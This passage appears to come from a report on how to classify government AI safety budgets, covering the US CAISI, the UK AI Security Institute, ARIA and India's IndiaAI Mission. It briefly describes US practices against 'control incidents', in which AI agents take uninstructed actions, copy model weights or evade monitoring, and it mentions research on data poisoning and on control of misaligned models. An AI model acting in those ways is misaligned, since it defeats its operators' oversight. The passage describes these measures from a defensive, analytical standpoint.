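Only the two cyber offence specialists have job titles related to one of the three catastrophic routes. No title mentions biology or chemistry, although NIST names biological and chemical threats. The physical scientists might be chemists, and CAISI could borrow biologists from NIST's biotechnology programme or buy expertise from a contractor.

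NIST expected to leave posts empty for part of the year, so it budgeted for 25 full-time equivalents in 2027. Most of the increase is for things other than pay and benefits. The largest items after those are $3.0 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for services from outside the government, $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges, and $1.8 million for equipment. Grants would receive $0.8 million.

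These figures come from the last column of an easily misread table. That column covers only the AI increase, but the others cover the whole programme, so the table's 2027 total of $222.9 million is about three times the AI request. That total also exceeds the $173 million requested for the whole programme, because NIST added the AI increase to the base without subtracting the cuts to the other two fields.

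### Targets, and two totals

NIST set a target for the number of published reports from its rapid testing of frontier models.

| Fiscal year | Reports with the increase | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 |

The extra $16 million in 2027 would buy four more reports. The target leaves out tests that CAISI does not publish, so each report may cost less than this suggests. The target also does not specify subjects, so CAISI could meet it with eight reports on Chinese chatbots and none on weapons.

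NIST has given two totals for CAISI under the request. The budget submission adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal showed an increase of $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

The gap of $1 million probably comes from inflation. NIST allowed $0.947 million for inflation across the whole AI line, and the $17.0 million rise in that line from the 2026 appropriation to the 2027 request includes that allowance. If CAISI started with the committees' $10 million and NIST credited it with the whole inflation allowance, its base would be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. Adding the programme increase of $16.053 million would give exactly $27 million. If so, the June slides counted inflation twice, once in the base and again in the increase. NIST has not published a reconciliation, but $27 million fits its detailed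 tables better.

On the same reading, the rest of the AI line would be $46 million in both years, and CAISI's share of the line would rise from 18 per cent to 37 per cent.

### What CAISI has published and agreed

CAISI's evaluations, guidance and agreements are better evidence than the request of what the existing money has paid for.

CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's page under the name it took in autumn 2026. The unit is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its tests belong in the strict share when they concern large-scale attacks or mass-casualty weapons. Other tasks on the page, such as studying how widely people use foreign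 AI systems or guarding American companies against foreign regulation, fall outside that share.

CAISI's published evaluations have mainly been of Chinese models. Its first report on DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, covered their performance, cost, resistance to hijacking and jailbreaking, and repetition of Chinese government narratives. In 2026 it evaluated two models that anyone can download and run, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which is made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

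| Output | Main purpose | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models, 2025 and 2026 | Compare capability and find security flaws | Security of AI systems; any tests for weapons or large attacks would be strict |
| Post on cheating in agent evaluations | Make test results more trustworthy | Standards and measurement, broad share |
| Agreement with the General Services Administration, 2026 | Support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI | Adoption support |
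| Agreement with OpenMined, 2026 | Joint research with a non-profit | Probably standards and measurement |
| Joint work with the UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Not clear from NIST's one-line notice | Not coded |
| Practices for incidents in training and testing, October 2026 | Keep AI agents under their operators' control | Catastrophic-risk work |

The comparisons of Chinese and American models do not fit the seven categories well. They are partly about security, because a foreign model might contain a backdoor, and partly about industrial competition. A report that also tested whether a downloadable model could help a novice obtain a pathogen would include some catastrophic-risk work. An auditor who knew the cost of each set of tests could divide the report's cost among the categories.

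The post on cheating can count toward the broad share because a model that cheats can make test results misleading, including those for dangerous skills. The agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, supports testing for USAi, a federal AI service. The agreement is meant to help agencies choose and use AI, though it may also keep bad products out of government.

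The clearest piece of catastrophic-risk work came in October 2026, when CAISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that the system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Actions that an attacker induces through a hidden instruction count as instructed and are not the primary cause of a control incident.

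Under the practices, operators should give agents only the access they need, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and watch for agents copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running a model where nobody can monitor it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should plant decoys to catch agents outside their permitted area, write rules for shutting agents down, and check that containment works before restarting them. The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA.

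Some of the incidents the document covers would be small, such as an unauthorised payment, but it still belongs in the strict share because its main purpose is to stop highly capable agents from escaping human control. A more cautious coder might put it under general reliability because the agencies do not limit it to very large harms.

NIST is doing related work under other headings. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents. The revision might include one part on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The first part would be cybersecurity and the second mostly general reliability, though either could touch on catastrophic risk.

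One of the six rows in the table clearly belongs in the strict share, but the proportion of CAISI's money that goes to catastrophic risk may differ from a sixth, because CAISI may spend far more on private tests of unreleased American models than on anything it publishes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October document drew on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards. The strict share of the AI line would be about 10 per cent if half of CAISI's $11 million went to catastrophic risk and 19 per cent if all of it did, and the published record does not allow a narrower range.

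Public information about what CAISI's budget funds may become even more limited. The Associated Press reports that in August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its evaluations. CAISI was still publishing some work, including the October guidance for companies, but an auditor cannot use that guidance to find out which models CAISI tested or what it tested them for. The unit had also lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired.

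### What the changes of name altered

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the renaming announcement kept "Safety" in the name and left the unit's responsibilities largely the same. The Commerce Department soon afterwards announced a name without the word "Safety".

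Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. In its announcement, the department complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. But a few days earlier, Lutnick had described the need for somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and promised that the government would not regulate the answer.

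Much of the AI Safety Institute's work carried over to CAISI. NIST (2025) told its advisers that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST, and the new task list included voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software skills. Biological and cyber threats were still on CAISI's task list in 2026.

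In 2024 the published evaluations covered American models shortly before or after release, but from 2025 they covered mainly Chinese models that were already public. The 2025 task list also gave CAISI an explicit role in trade policy, with instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to secure American dominance of international standards. Both the tasks and the published work shifted towards competition with China, so the change was more than relabelling. It is less clear whether the unit did less work on catastrophic risk, because its private tests of American models may have continued at the same rate.

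The autumn 2026 name change was much closer to pure relabelling. ExecutiveGov describes an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. CAISI became CAISSI, and its published task list stayed nearly the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* page dates from 2017 and still leads to the AI Risk Management Framework, but NIST last modified it on September 30, 2026. The heading might mislead readers into thinking that NIST has had a superintelligence programme for nine years.

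In May 2026 NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations that advises it on AI. It became the NIST AI Consortium, with a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The National (2026) quotes NIST as saying that the new name reflects the group's "newly expanded goals". But the six task groups NIST announced were all about measuring and evaluating AI. A few months after the change of name, a further group took up work on loss of control, covering the monitoring and containment of AI agents, and its members commented on the October incident practices.

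An auditor who searched American budgets only for "AI safety" would miss all of this. They would see a safety institute disappear in 2025, although the unit kept testing models and in 2026 produced its most direct work on loss of control.

### Fiscal 2027 and the White House accord

By late November 2026 Congress had not decided on the request. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST $725 million for research, excluding members' earmarked projects. That is $119 million below the 2026 level, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and slightly less than the administration requested. If NIST received that sum and AI received the full $73 million, funding for the agency's other research would fall by about 17 per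 cent.

The Senate acted later, with its Appropriations Committee (2026) announcing the release of five funding bills in November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists artificial intelligence among the fields of research the committee supports at NIST and two other agencies. Anything the statement recommends for CAISI is only a proposal until both chambers pass the same bill. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the committee's chair had not said when it would debate its bills.

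A temporary funding law funded the government until December 11. Such laws usually continue the previous year's rate and leave out requested increases, which fits the $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported for CAISI in November. An auditor should therefore not record the $27 million as CAISI's 2027 budget.

On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise money for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. An authorisation lets Congress provide money later but provides none itself, so an auditor should not add it to an appropriation for the same work.

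The White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which leading AI companies promised to police themselves, came with no announced money for CAISI. Days later President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* lists its four leaders and its duties but no budget. The White House later asked for exceptions to the next temporary funding law. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mentions only those for munitions, a battleship and missile defence, but Defense Daily covers the military and could have left out a smaller request for CAISI.

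New money might also appear outside NIST. The NSA has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write the October incident practices, and the Associated Press reports that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more funding. Those ties could also make the money harder to track, since NIST publishes a budget line for AI and the NSA's budget is secret.

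## The UK AI Security Institute and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and researches ways to make them safer. Its budget is about £60 million a year, several times CAISI's, and most of its research areas concern catastrophic risk. Its strict share is probably higher than that of any programme described so far, but nobody outside government can calculate it because the public figures do not break down AISI's spending by team.

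### What the £240 million amounts to

In the June 2025 Spending Review, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for AISI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Annual figures that DSIT published in October show that AISI was to receive £60 million in each of the four years after 2025/26, 9 per cent less than the £66 million it had that year. In a footnote to the table, DSIT describes the money as funding activity "to maintain current operations".

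Inflation makes the cut larger in real terms. The Treasury's GDP deflator is the official measure for adjusting public budgets for inflation, and it relies on forecasts for future years. The table uses two round inflation rates as an illustration.

| Year | Cash, £ million | In 2025/26 prices, 2% inflation | In 2025/26 prices, 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
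| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 240 | 228.5 | 223.0 |

By 2029/30 the budget would buy 16 per cent less than in 2025/26 at the lower rate and 19 per cent less at the higher one. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow in real terms over the same years.

AISI's costs may rise faster than general prices. In July 2026 it warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber skills, because results depend on how much computing the testers pay for. The most informative tests "may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). On a flat budget, AISI would have had to run fewer of these tests or take money from other work.

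The government reversed the cut in October 2026. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million. It specified three years for a smaller sum for economic research but gave no period for AISI's money, so the annual increase cannot be calculated. If AISI receives equal parts over the three years to March 2030, it will have £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025/26. If the money has to last five years and the £60 million a year continues, it will have £84 million a year.

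Press reports can make the older sums look larger than they were. Mint's *AI oversight* calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind, thanks to £240 million from the government in 2025 "and an annual budget of about £66 million". The £240 million is the total of the annual budgets for the four years after 2025/26, but a reader could easily mistake it for extra money and add the two figures together.

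### The same money in a growth plan

The government also counted the £240 million as spending on economic growth. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that DSIT's settlement included £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building up the AI industry and increasing AI use. AISI's money was part of that £2 billion. The rest was to fund projects including a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research, up to £500 million for a unit backing British AI companies, and £48 million for PhD students. Highways Magazine also lists a fund to help public services adopt AI.

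AISI therefore accounted for 12 per cent of the package. Describing the whole £2 billion as safety spending would overstate AISI's part about eightfold. The total would also be wrong, at £2.24 billion, if £240 million for safety were added to £2 billion for growth, because this would count AISI twice.

The department's annual report (DSIT, 2026) lists the £240 million for AISI under "growth and prosperity", alongside quantum computing and space. It describes AISI's research in a separate chapter, "technology you can trust", alongside online safety for children, and does not give the funding there.

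The £240 million belongs with safety spending on DSIT's own description. Even in its growth chapter, DSIT describes it as money to give government "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Ministers do have an argument for the growth heading. When they renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would boost public confidence in AI and so "drive its uptake across the economy", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. This may well be true, since a hospital is more likely to buy a system that somebody competent has tested. But the testing does not become adoption support just because the government hopes it will later increase uptake.

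An auditor can avoid the double count by listing each sum once, with a separate column for every heading it appears under. The growth total without AISI is then £1.76 billion.

### What the new name changed

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee to explain the change.

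| Subject | What happened to it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Catastrophic-risk work if the attacks are large |
| Risks from the models themselves, without a malicious user | Kept | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Ruled out as a focus | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Added, with a new team | Outside the strict share |

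The institute probably hadn't done much work on bias before, so the table is not good evidence of a large change. Ian Hogarth, who chairs it, said in the UK government's announcement that its focus had been on security "from the start", and Kyle said that its work "won't change". Both men had reason to play down the disruption, but an earlier official description supports their account. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* described the focus up to then as the misuse of AI models and the inadvertent harm they might cause.

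Kyle told the committee that other DSIT schemes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. The Challenge's funding might once have been labelled AI safety, like the institute's, but a search for "AI security" would now miss it.

The new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office and studies, among other subjects, how to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. This is important work on a grave harm, but it does not concern any of the three routes to catastrophe. It protects people from criminals who use AI, rather than protecting AI systems from attackers, so it doesn't fit the other categories well either and needs its own row, as AI applications do.

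Kyle's letter suggests that the institute was still studying loss of control, although the word "security" could imply otherwise, since most security work assumes an adversary. He closed the letter by citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models as well as from the people misusing them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question that December, Narayan (2025) described the institute's role as building evidence on risks such as loss of control.

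The change may have raised or lowered the strict share. Ending any work on bias would raise it and adding a crime team would lower it, but without staff numbers for each team there is no way to tell which effect was larger. Most of the work continued under the new name.

### Staff, computing and research areas

Departmental accounts show little of what happens inside AISI. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff. But the department's table of main spending areas has no line for AISI, whose money probably falls under a broad heading such as "Other", which came to £600 million in 2025/26. An auditor also can't estimate AISI's actual spending from that of the department's AI group, because a supercomputer project caused the group to spend £21.3 million less than planned, a gap equal to about a third of AISI's budget.

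Technical staff probably account for only part of the money. If 100 of them cost £200,000 each, including pensions and office costs, the total would be £20 million, less than a third of the £66 million. The rest would go on computing, grants, contracts, and the policy and operations teams. The AI Security Institute does not give the size of those teams on its website.

Computing is especially hard to cost because AISI has priority access to publicly owned machines, worth more than £1.5 billion, that DSIT funds under other headings. The £66 million may therefore understate what the research costs the public, but £1.5 billion would greatly overstate it because many other researchers use the same machines.

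Parliament has not filled the gap so far. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's "capacity, resources and global partnerships". The government's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), describes agreements with CAISI and Singapore's institute but gives no figures on resources. A narrower question, such as how many full-time staff each research team had on a given date, might do better.

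AISI's website lists its research areas and the question each one addresses. The table adds two areas that ministers name elsewhere: criminal misuse, and the chemical and biological risks named in Lloyd's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

| Research area | What AISI studies | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risks | Whether models help with dangerous science | Catastrophic-risk work |
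| Cyber misuse | How much models can assist attacks | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Autonomy | Whether models can copy themselves, do AI research or evade control | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Control | How to oversee a model that may be misaligned | Catastrophic-risk work |
| Safeguards | How well protections against misuse work | Catastrophic-risk work where the misuse involves weapons or large attacks; otherwise security |
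| Alignment | How reliably models behave as intended | Catastrophic-risk work where the stated reason is loss of control; otherwise reliability, broad share |
| Human influence | How AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy | Fairness, privacy and transparency |
| Societal resilience | How society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI | Mostly reliability, broad share doubtful |
| Criminal misuse | Fraud, abuse images and other crime | Separate row, outside both shares |

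Four of the nine areas clearly belong in the strict share, and safeguards and alignment could bring the number to six. If every area cost the same, the strict share would be between 44 and 67 per cent. Their costs almost certainly differ, since cyber tests need a lot of computing and a small team may study human influence with little more than surveys. But the strict share would fall below a quarter only if the four clear areas had much smaller budgets than the rest. That seems unlikely, because DSIT chose to highlight cyber, chemical and biological capabilities from AISI's main report of the year.

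AISI's publications mostly fit this description. The next table lists the five that ministers, the department or the press singled out, so they are not a random sample.

| Output | What it does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Trends Report | Tracks what advanced models can do in cyber, chemistry and biology, among other fields | Mainly catastrophic-risk work |
| Inspect | Gives anyone free software for testing models | Standards and measurement, broad share |
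| Study of data poisoning | Examines hidden behaviour planted through training data | Security of AI systems, broad share |
| Red-teaming of AI agents | Attacks agents to find their weaknesses | Security of AI systems, broad share |
| Briefing on computing budgets | Shows how cheap tests can understate cyber risk | Catastrophic-risk work |

The poisoning and red-teaming studies are listed in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), which answers an MP's question about attacks on British AI systems, so he chose examples about attacks. A question about biological weapons would have produced a different list, and a coder working from that list would have found a higher strict share.

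Inspect is the hardest of the five to place. AISI built it to test advanced models, including their dangerous skills, but other researchers can use it to measure how well a model does arithmetic. It belongs under standards and measurement because its design is general. If AISI's records showed that its staff used Inspect mainly for weapons and cyber tests, there would be a good case for counting its development cost in the strict share.

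AISI also tests some models before release and shares findings with allied governments and security agencies, so it probably does more work on weapons than its publications show.

### Three grant schemes

AISI also pays outside researchers through three main schemes.

| Scheme | Sum | Subjects | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million in the first phase, £8.5 million planned | Harm that arises when AI enters finance, healthcare, energy and other systems | Mixed, with a low strict share |
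| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | Mostly catastrophic-risk work |
| Alignment Project | £15 million, with other funders | Misaligned AI systems | Catastrophic-risk work, some reliability |

"Systemic" safety concerns the services and infrastructure around a model, not just the model itself. A model that passes every laboratory test might still do damage if several banks rely on it and it makes the same mistake in all of them. AISI launched the scheme with two public research funders, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the planned total as £8.5 million.

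Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists three examples of the research AISI wanted, and each belongs in a different category. A project to protect the public from AI-generated misinformation counts as transparency. One to protect an energy system from an AI-enabled cyberattack counts as cybersecurity, unless it concerns attacks large enough to do very great harm, in which case it can count as catastrophic-risk work. Research on the side effects of AI systems that act autonomously on digital platforms is general reliability work, unless the applicants have loss of control in mind.

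The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. Cummings (2026), in *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants*, puts the total at about £4 million. The actual sum may be lower, because 20 grants would reach £4 million only if every one were at the limit. Cummings describes projects on misinformation, critical infrastructure and how people interact with AI models. Judging by those themes, only the infrastructure projects are likely candidates for the strict share.

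The Alignment Project is at the other end of the range. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes it as funding research to keep advanced AI systems safe and secure, in response to the risks from misaligned systems. That stated purpose justifies classifying the programme as a whole as catastrophic-risk work. Individual grants could fall outside that category, for instance if a team studied why chatbots misunderstand instructions without mentioning control.

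The £15 million comes from AISI and other funders, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and ARIA, a British research agency. Crediting the full sum to AISI and then adding Canadian or ARIA spending would count part of it twice.

The strict share of the grants depends on how much of the Alignment Project its partners funded. The first phase of the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project total £24 million. If every Alignment Project grant qualifies and nothing else does, the strict share is 63 per cent. If the whole Challenge Fund qualifies too, it is 83 per cent. But if partners supplied £10 million of the Alignment Project, AISI's own grants would total £14 million, and the two shares would fall to 36 and 71 per cent.

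AISI's website lists over £15 million in grants, which is hard to reconcile with the £24 million figure. The lower figure may cover the Alignment Project alone. Even £24 million, spread over three years, would be £8 million a year, or about an eighth of AISI's budget, so a search of grant records would miss most of what AISI does.

### Two descriptions of the Challenge Fund

The UK government described the Challenge Fund very differently to the press and to applicants. Its March 2025 press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, mentions AI adoption seven times, counting the title. It presents the research as a way to increase public confidence, remove barriers for firms that want to use AI, and so raise growth.

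The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, the official page for applicants, gives the fund's aims as stimulating good research in AISI's priority areas, paying for new ideas, and bringing the institute closer to universities. It does not mention adoption. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, of which only the last has much to do with the use of AI across the economy.

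The funder has stated two purposes for the £5 million in writing, though a coder who read only the press release might classify all of it as adoption support. The page for applicants is better evidence because it sets out what researchers should propose. In it, AISI asks for a clear path to impact and for research that would not happen without the grant. It does not ask how projects would increase adoption, as it presumably would if adoption were the main purpose.

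The press release has some value as evidence. It also describes research on human oversight of autonomous systems and on preventing misuse, which matches the priorities. And if ministers judge the fund by whether more firms use AI, later rounds could move towards work with quick commercial benefits. The systemic grants started in a similar way. Quinn's *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research* quotes Peter Kyle as saying at their launch, "My focus is on speeding up the adoption of AI". An auditor could test for such a shift by comparing the abstracts from successive rounds.

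Neither description shows how the £5 million divides among the four priorities. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects, and a few large grants for societal resilience would noticeably change the totals. AISI normally pays at the end of a project, once it has approved a final report, so a grant it awards in one financial year may appear in the accounts a year or two later.

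### "AI security" in the 2026 Budget

AISI's extra £120 million was part of a larger package that the Treasury announced under the heading "AI Security". *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the autumn Budget by the industry association techUK, puts the AI security total at more than £415 million.

| Item | £ million | What it pays for | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing AI systems, research, technical standards | Mainly catastrophic-risk work |
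| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | AI that detects and tracks biological threats | Application, outside both shares |
| Biological surveillance and medicines | 65 | Monitoring, and countermeasures for priority pathogens | Outside both shares |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure | Cybersecurity, broad share |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents that defend against cyberattack | Cybersecurity, broad share |

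The £120 million is 29 per cent of the total for these five items, which is roughly the most the strict share could be. The true figure is probably lower, because some of AISI's money will go on standards and crime. Adding the two cyber items gives a broad share of 60 per cent.

Like the water filters that GAO removed from the nanotechnology budget, the biosecurity laboratory applies a technology to some other hazard, in this case disease. The AI minister nonetheless said that it would help Britain lead the world in "AI safety and security". There is a reasonable case for including it, since the Treasury also refers to "AI-enabled threats", and better surveillance would help to contain a pathogen made with a model's help. The Treasury does not describe countering such threats as the laboratory's main purpose, but if the laboratory's own plans did, its £100 million would move into the strict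 share.

The cyber items are harder to classify. Six days before the Budget, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new vulnerability centre could help prevent large attacks that exploit such flaws. But it will also find ordinary weaknesses that any competent criminal could exploit, and the Treasury describes its purpose in general terms. It therefore belongs in the broad share until more detailed plans appear.

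OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits should not be counted in any of the totals, because they are not public money and would be worth much less if the companies cut their prices.

techUK's list omits a strong candidate for the strict share. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit's main purpose appears to be dealing with agents that escape human control, but an audit of AISI's budget line alone would miss it. If the £40 million is on top of the £415 million, the ceiling for the strict share rises to 35 per cent.

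### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that may well fail. Its Safeguarded AI programme works on mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds both ARIA and the AI Security Institute, but ARIA's budget is not labelled as safety spending, so a search for safety budgets would not find the programme.

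DSIT's table has a single line for all of ARIA, which rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The total for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 is £1.22 billion, about five times the table's figure for AISI. Safeguarded AI can account for only part of that. To find out how much, an auditor would need ARIA's records of individual awards, showing what it has paid as well as what it planned. In 2025/26 ARIA spent £152 million, 17 per cent less than the figure in DSIT's table.

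Safeguarded AI's awards may be hard to classify, like those of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Safeguarded AI as a whole may aim to keep highly capable systems under control, but many of its grants pay for mathematics and software tools whose descriptions never mention that aim.

In such cases the coder should give the programme's documents more weight than for NSF. NSF invited proposals from many fields and chose among them, so each team brought its own purpose. When an agency designs a programme around one goal and pays for the parts needed to reach it, a grant for a software tool exists because of that goal, so the programme's main purpose is a fair guide to the grant's. The coder should still check that the researchers could plausibly deliver the part. Otherwise any grant in pure mathematics could be counted in the strict share just because of the programme's introduction.

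Research agencies also change programmes partway through. If ARIA widened or narrowed the aims of Safeguarded AI, an auditor should classify each award by the aims in force when it was made. Applying the latest description to every award would repeat the European Commission's mistake of changing its climate coefficients retroactively.

ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project could be counted twice, because the money starts in ARIA's line of the DSIT table but the grants appear under a scheme that AISI runs. A total of British spending should include it once, in whichever body's figures the auditor uses for the scheme. When comparing the two bodies, it belongs with ARIA, which could have spent the money on something else.

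## India's Safe and Trusted AI budget

India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore. Of that, ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2 per cent, is for the Safe and Trusted AI component. By October 2026 officials had chosen 13 projects for it. Judging by their titles, none has catastrophic risk as its main purpose, and three could count toward the broad share.

### The allocation

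A crore is 10 million, so ₹20.46 crore is 204.6 million rupees. At 85 rupees to the dollar, roughly the rate in December 2024, that is about $2.4 million, or just under half a million dollars a year. The whole Mission's budget is about $1.2 billion. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), divides that budget among seven "pillars" and a line for overheads.

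| Component | ₹ crore | $ million, roughly | Share | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 537 | 44.0% | Access to at least 10,000 AI chips |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 232 | 19.0% | Indian-built AI models |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 229 | 18.7% | Support for AI startups |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 104 | 8.5% | Fellowships and training laboratories |
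| Application Development | 689.05 | 81 | 6.6% | AI for health, farming and public services |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 23 | 1.9% | Public data in a form AI developers can use |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 12 | 1.0% | Running costs |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 2.4 | 0.2% | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI |

The plan allocates 223 rupees to computing, 95 to startup finance and five to overheads for every rupee it allocates to Safe and Trusted AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has well over a hundred times as much money a year as Safe and Trusted AI, but researchers cost less in India, so the gap in the amount of work is probably smaller.

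Even if every Safe and Trusted project dealt with catastrophic risk, that work would make up only 0.2 per cent of the Mission's labelled spending. In its announcement on the prime minister's website, PMIndia, the Cabinet credits the whole Mission with promoting "responsible, inclusive growth" in Indian AI. Treating that phrase as a safety label and counting the full ₹10,371.92 crore would overstate the safety allocation by a factor of about 500.

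Some related work falls outside the label. For instance, the ministry booked a hackathon on preventing cybercrime under Application Development. The hackathon would count as cybersecurity or criminal misuse, so including it would not raise the strict share.

### What the Mission has spent

The table in the ministry's answer gives a five-year plan, and the Mission has spent far less than the plan implies. The figures below come from a 2026 report by an Indian parliamentary committee. India's fiscal year begins on April 1, and a revised estimate is the government's updated figure for a year still under way.

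| Fiscal year | Original budget, ₹ crore | Revised estimate | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by December 31, 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | Not yet set | Not yet reported |

By the end of 2025, about 21 months after the Cabinet approved it, the Mission had spent ₹276 crore, or 2.7 per cent of its announced five-year total. If it spends all of the revised estimate for 2025–26 and the budget for 2026–27, it will have spent about ₹1,819 crore in three years. It would then need to spend more than ₹8,500 crore in the last two years to reach the announced total.

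Das (2026), in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*, reports that low spending on the Mission and other programmes led the finance ministry to reduce MeitY's whole allocation. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, reports that the Mission has used less than half of its budget since launch. That figure is generous because Menon counts the revised estimate for 2025–26 as spent. By December 31, the Mission had spent only 13 per cent of that year's original budget.

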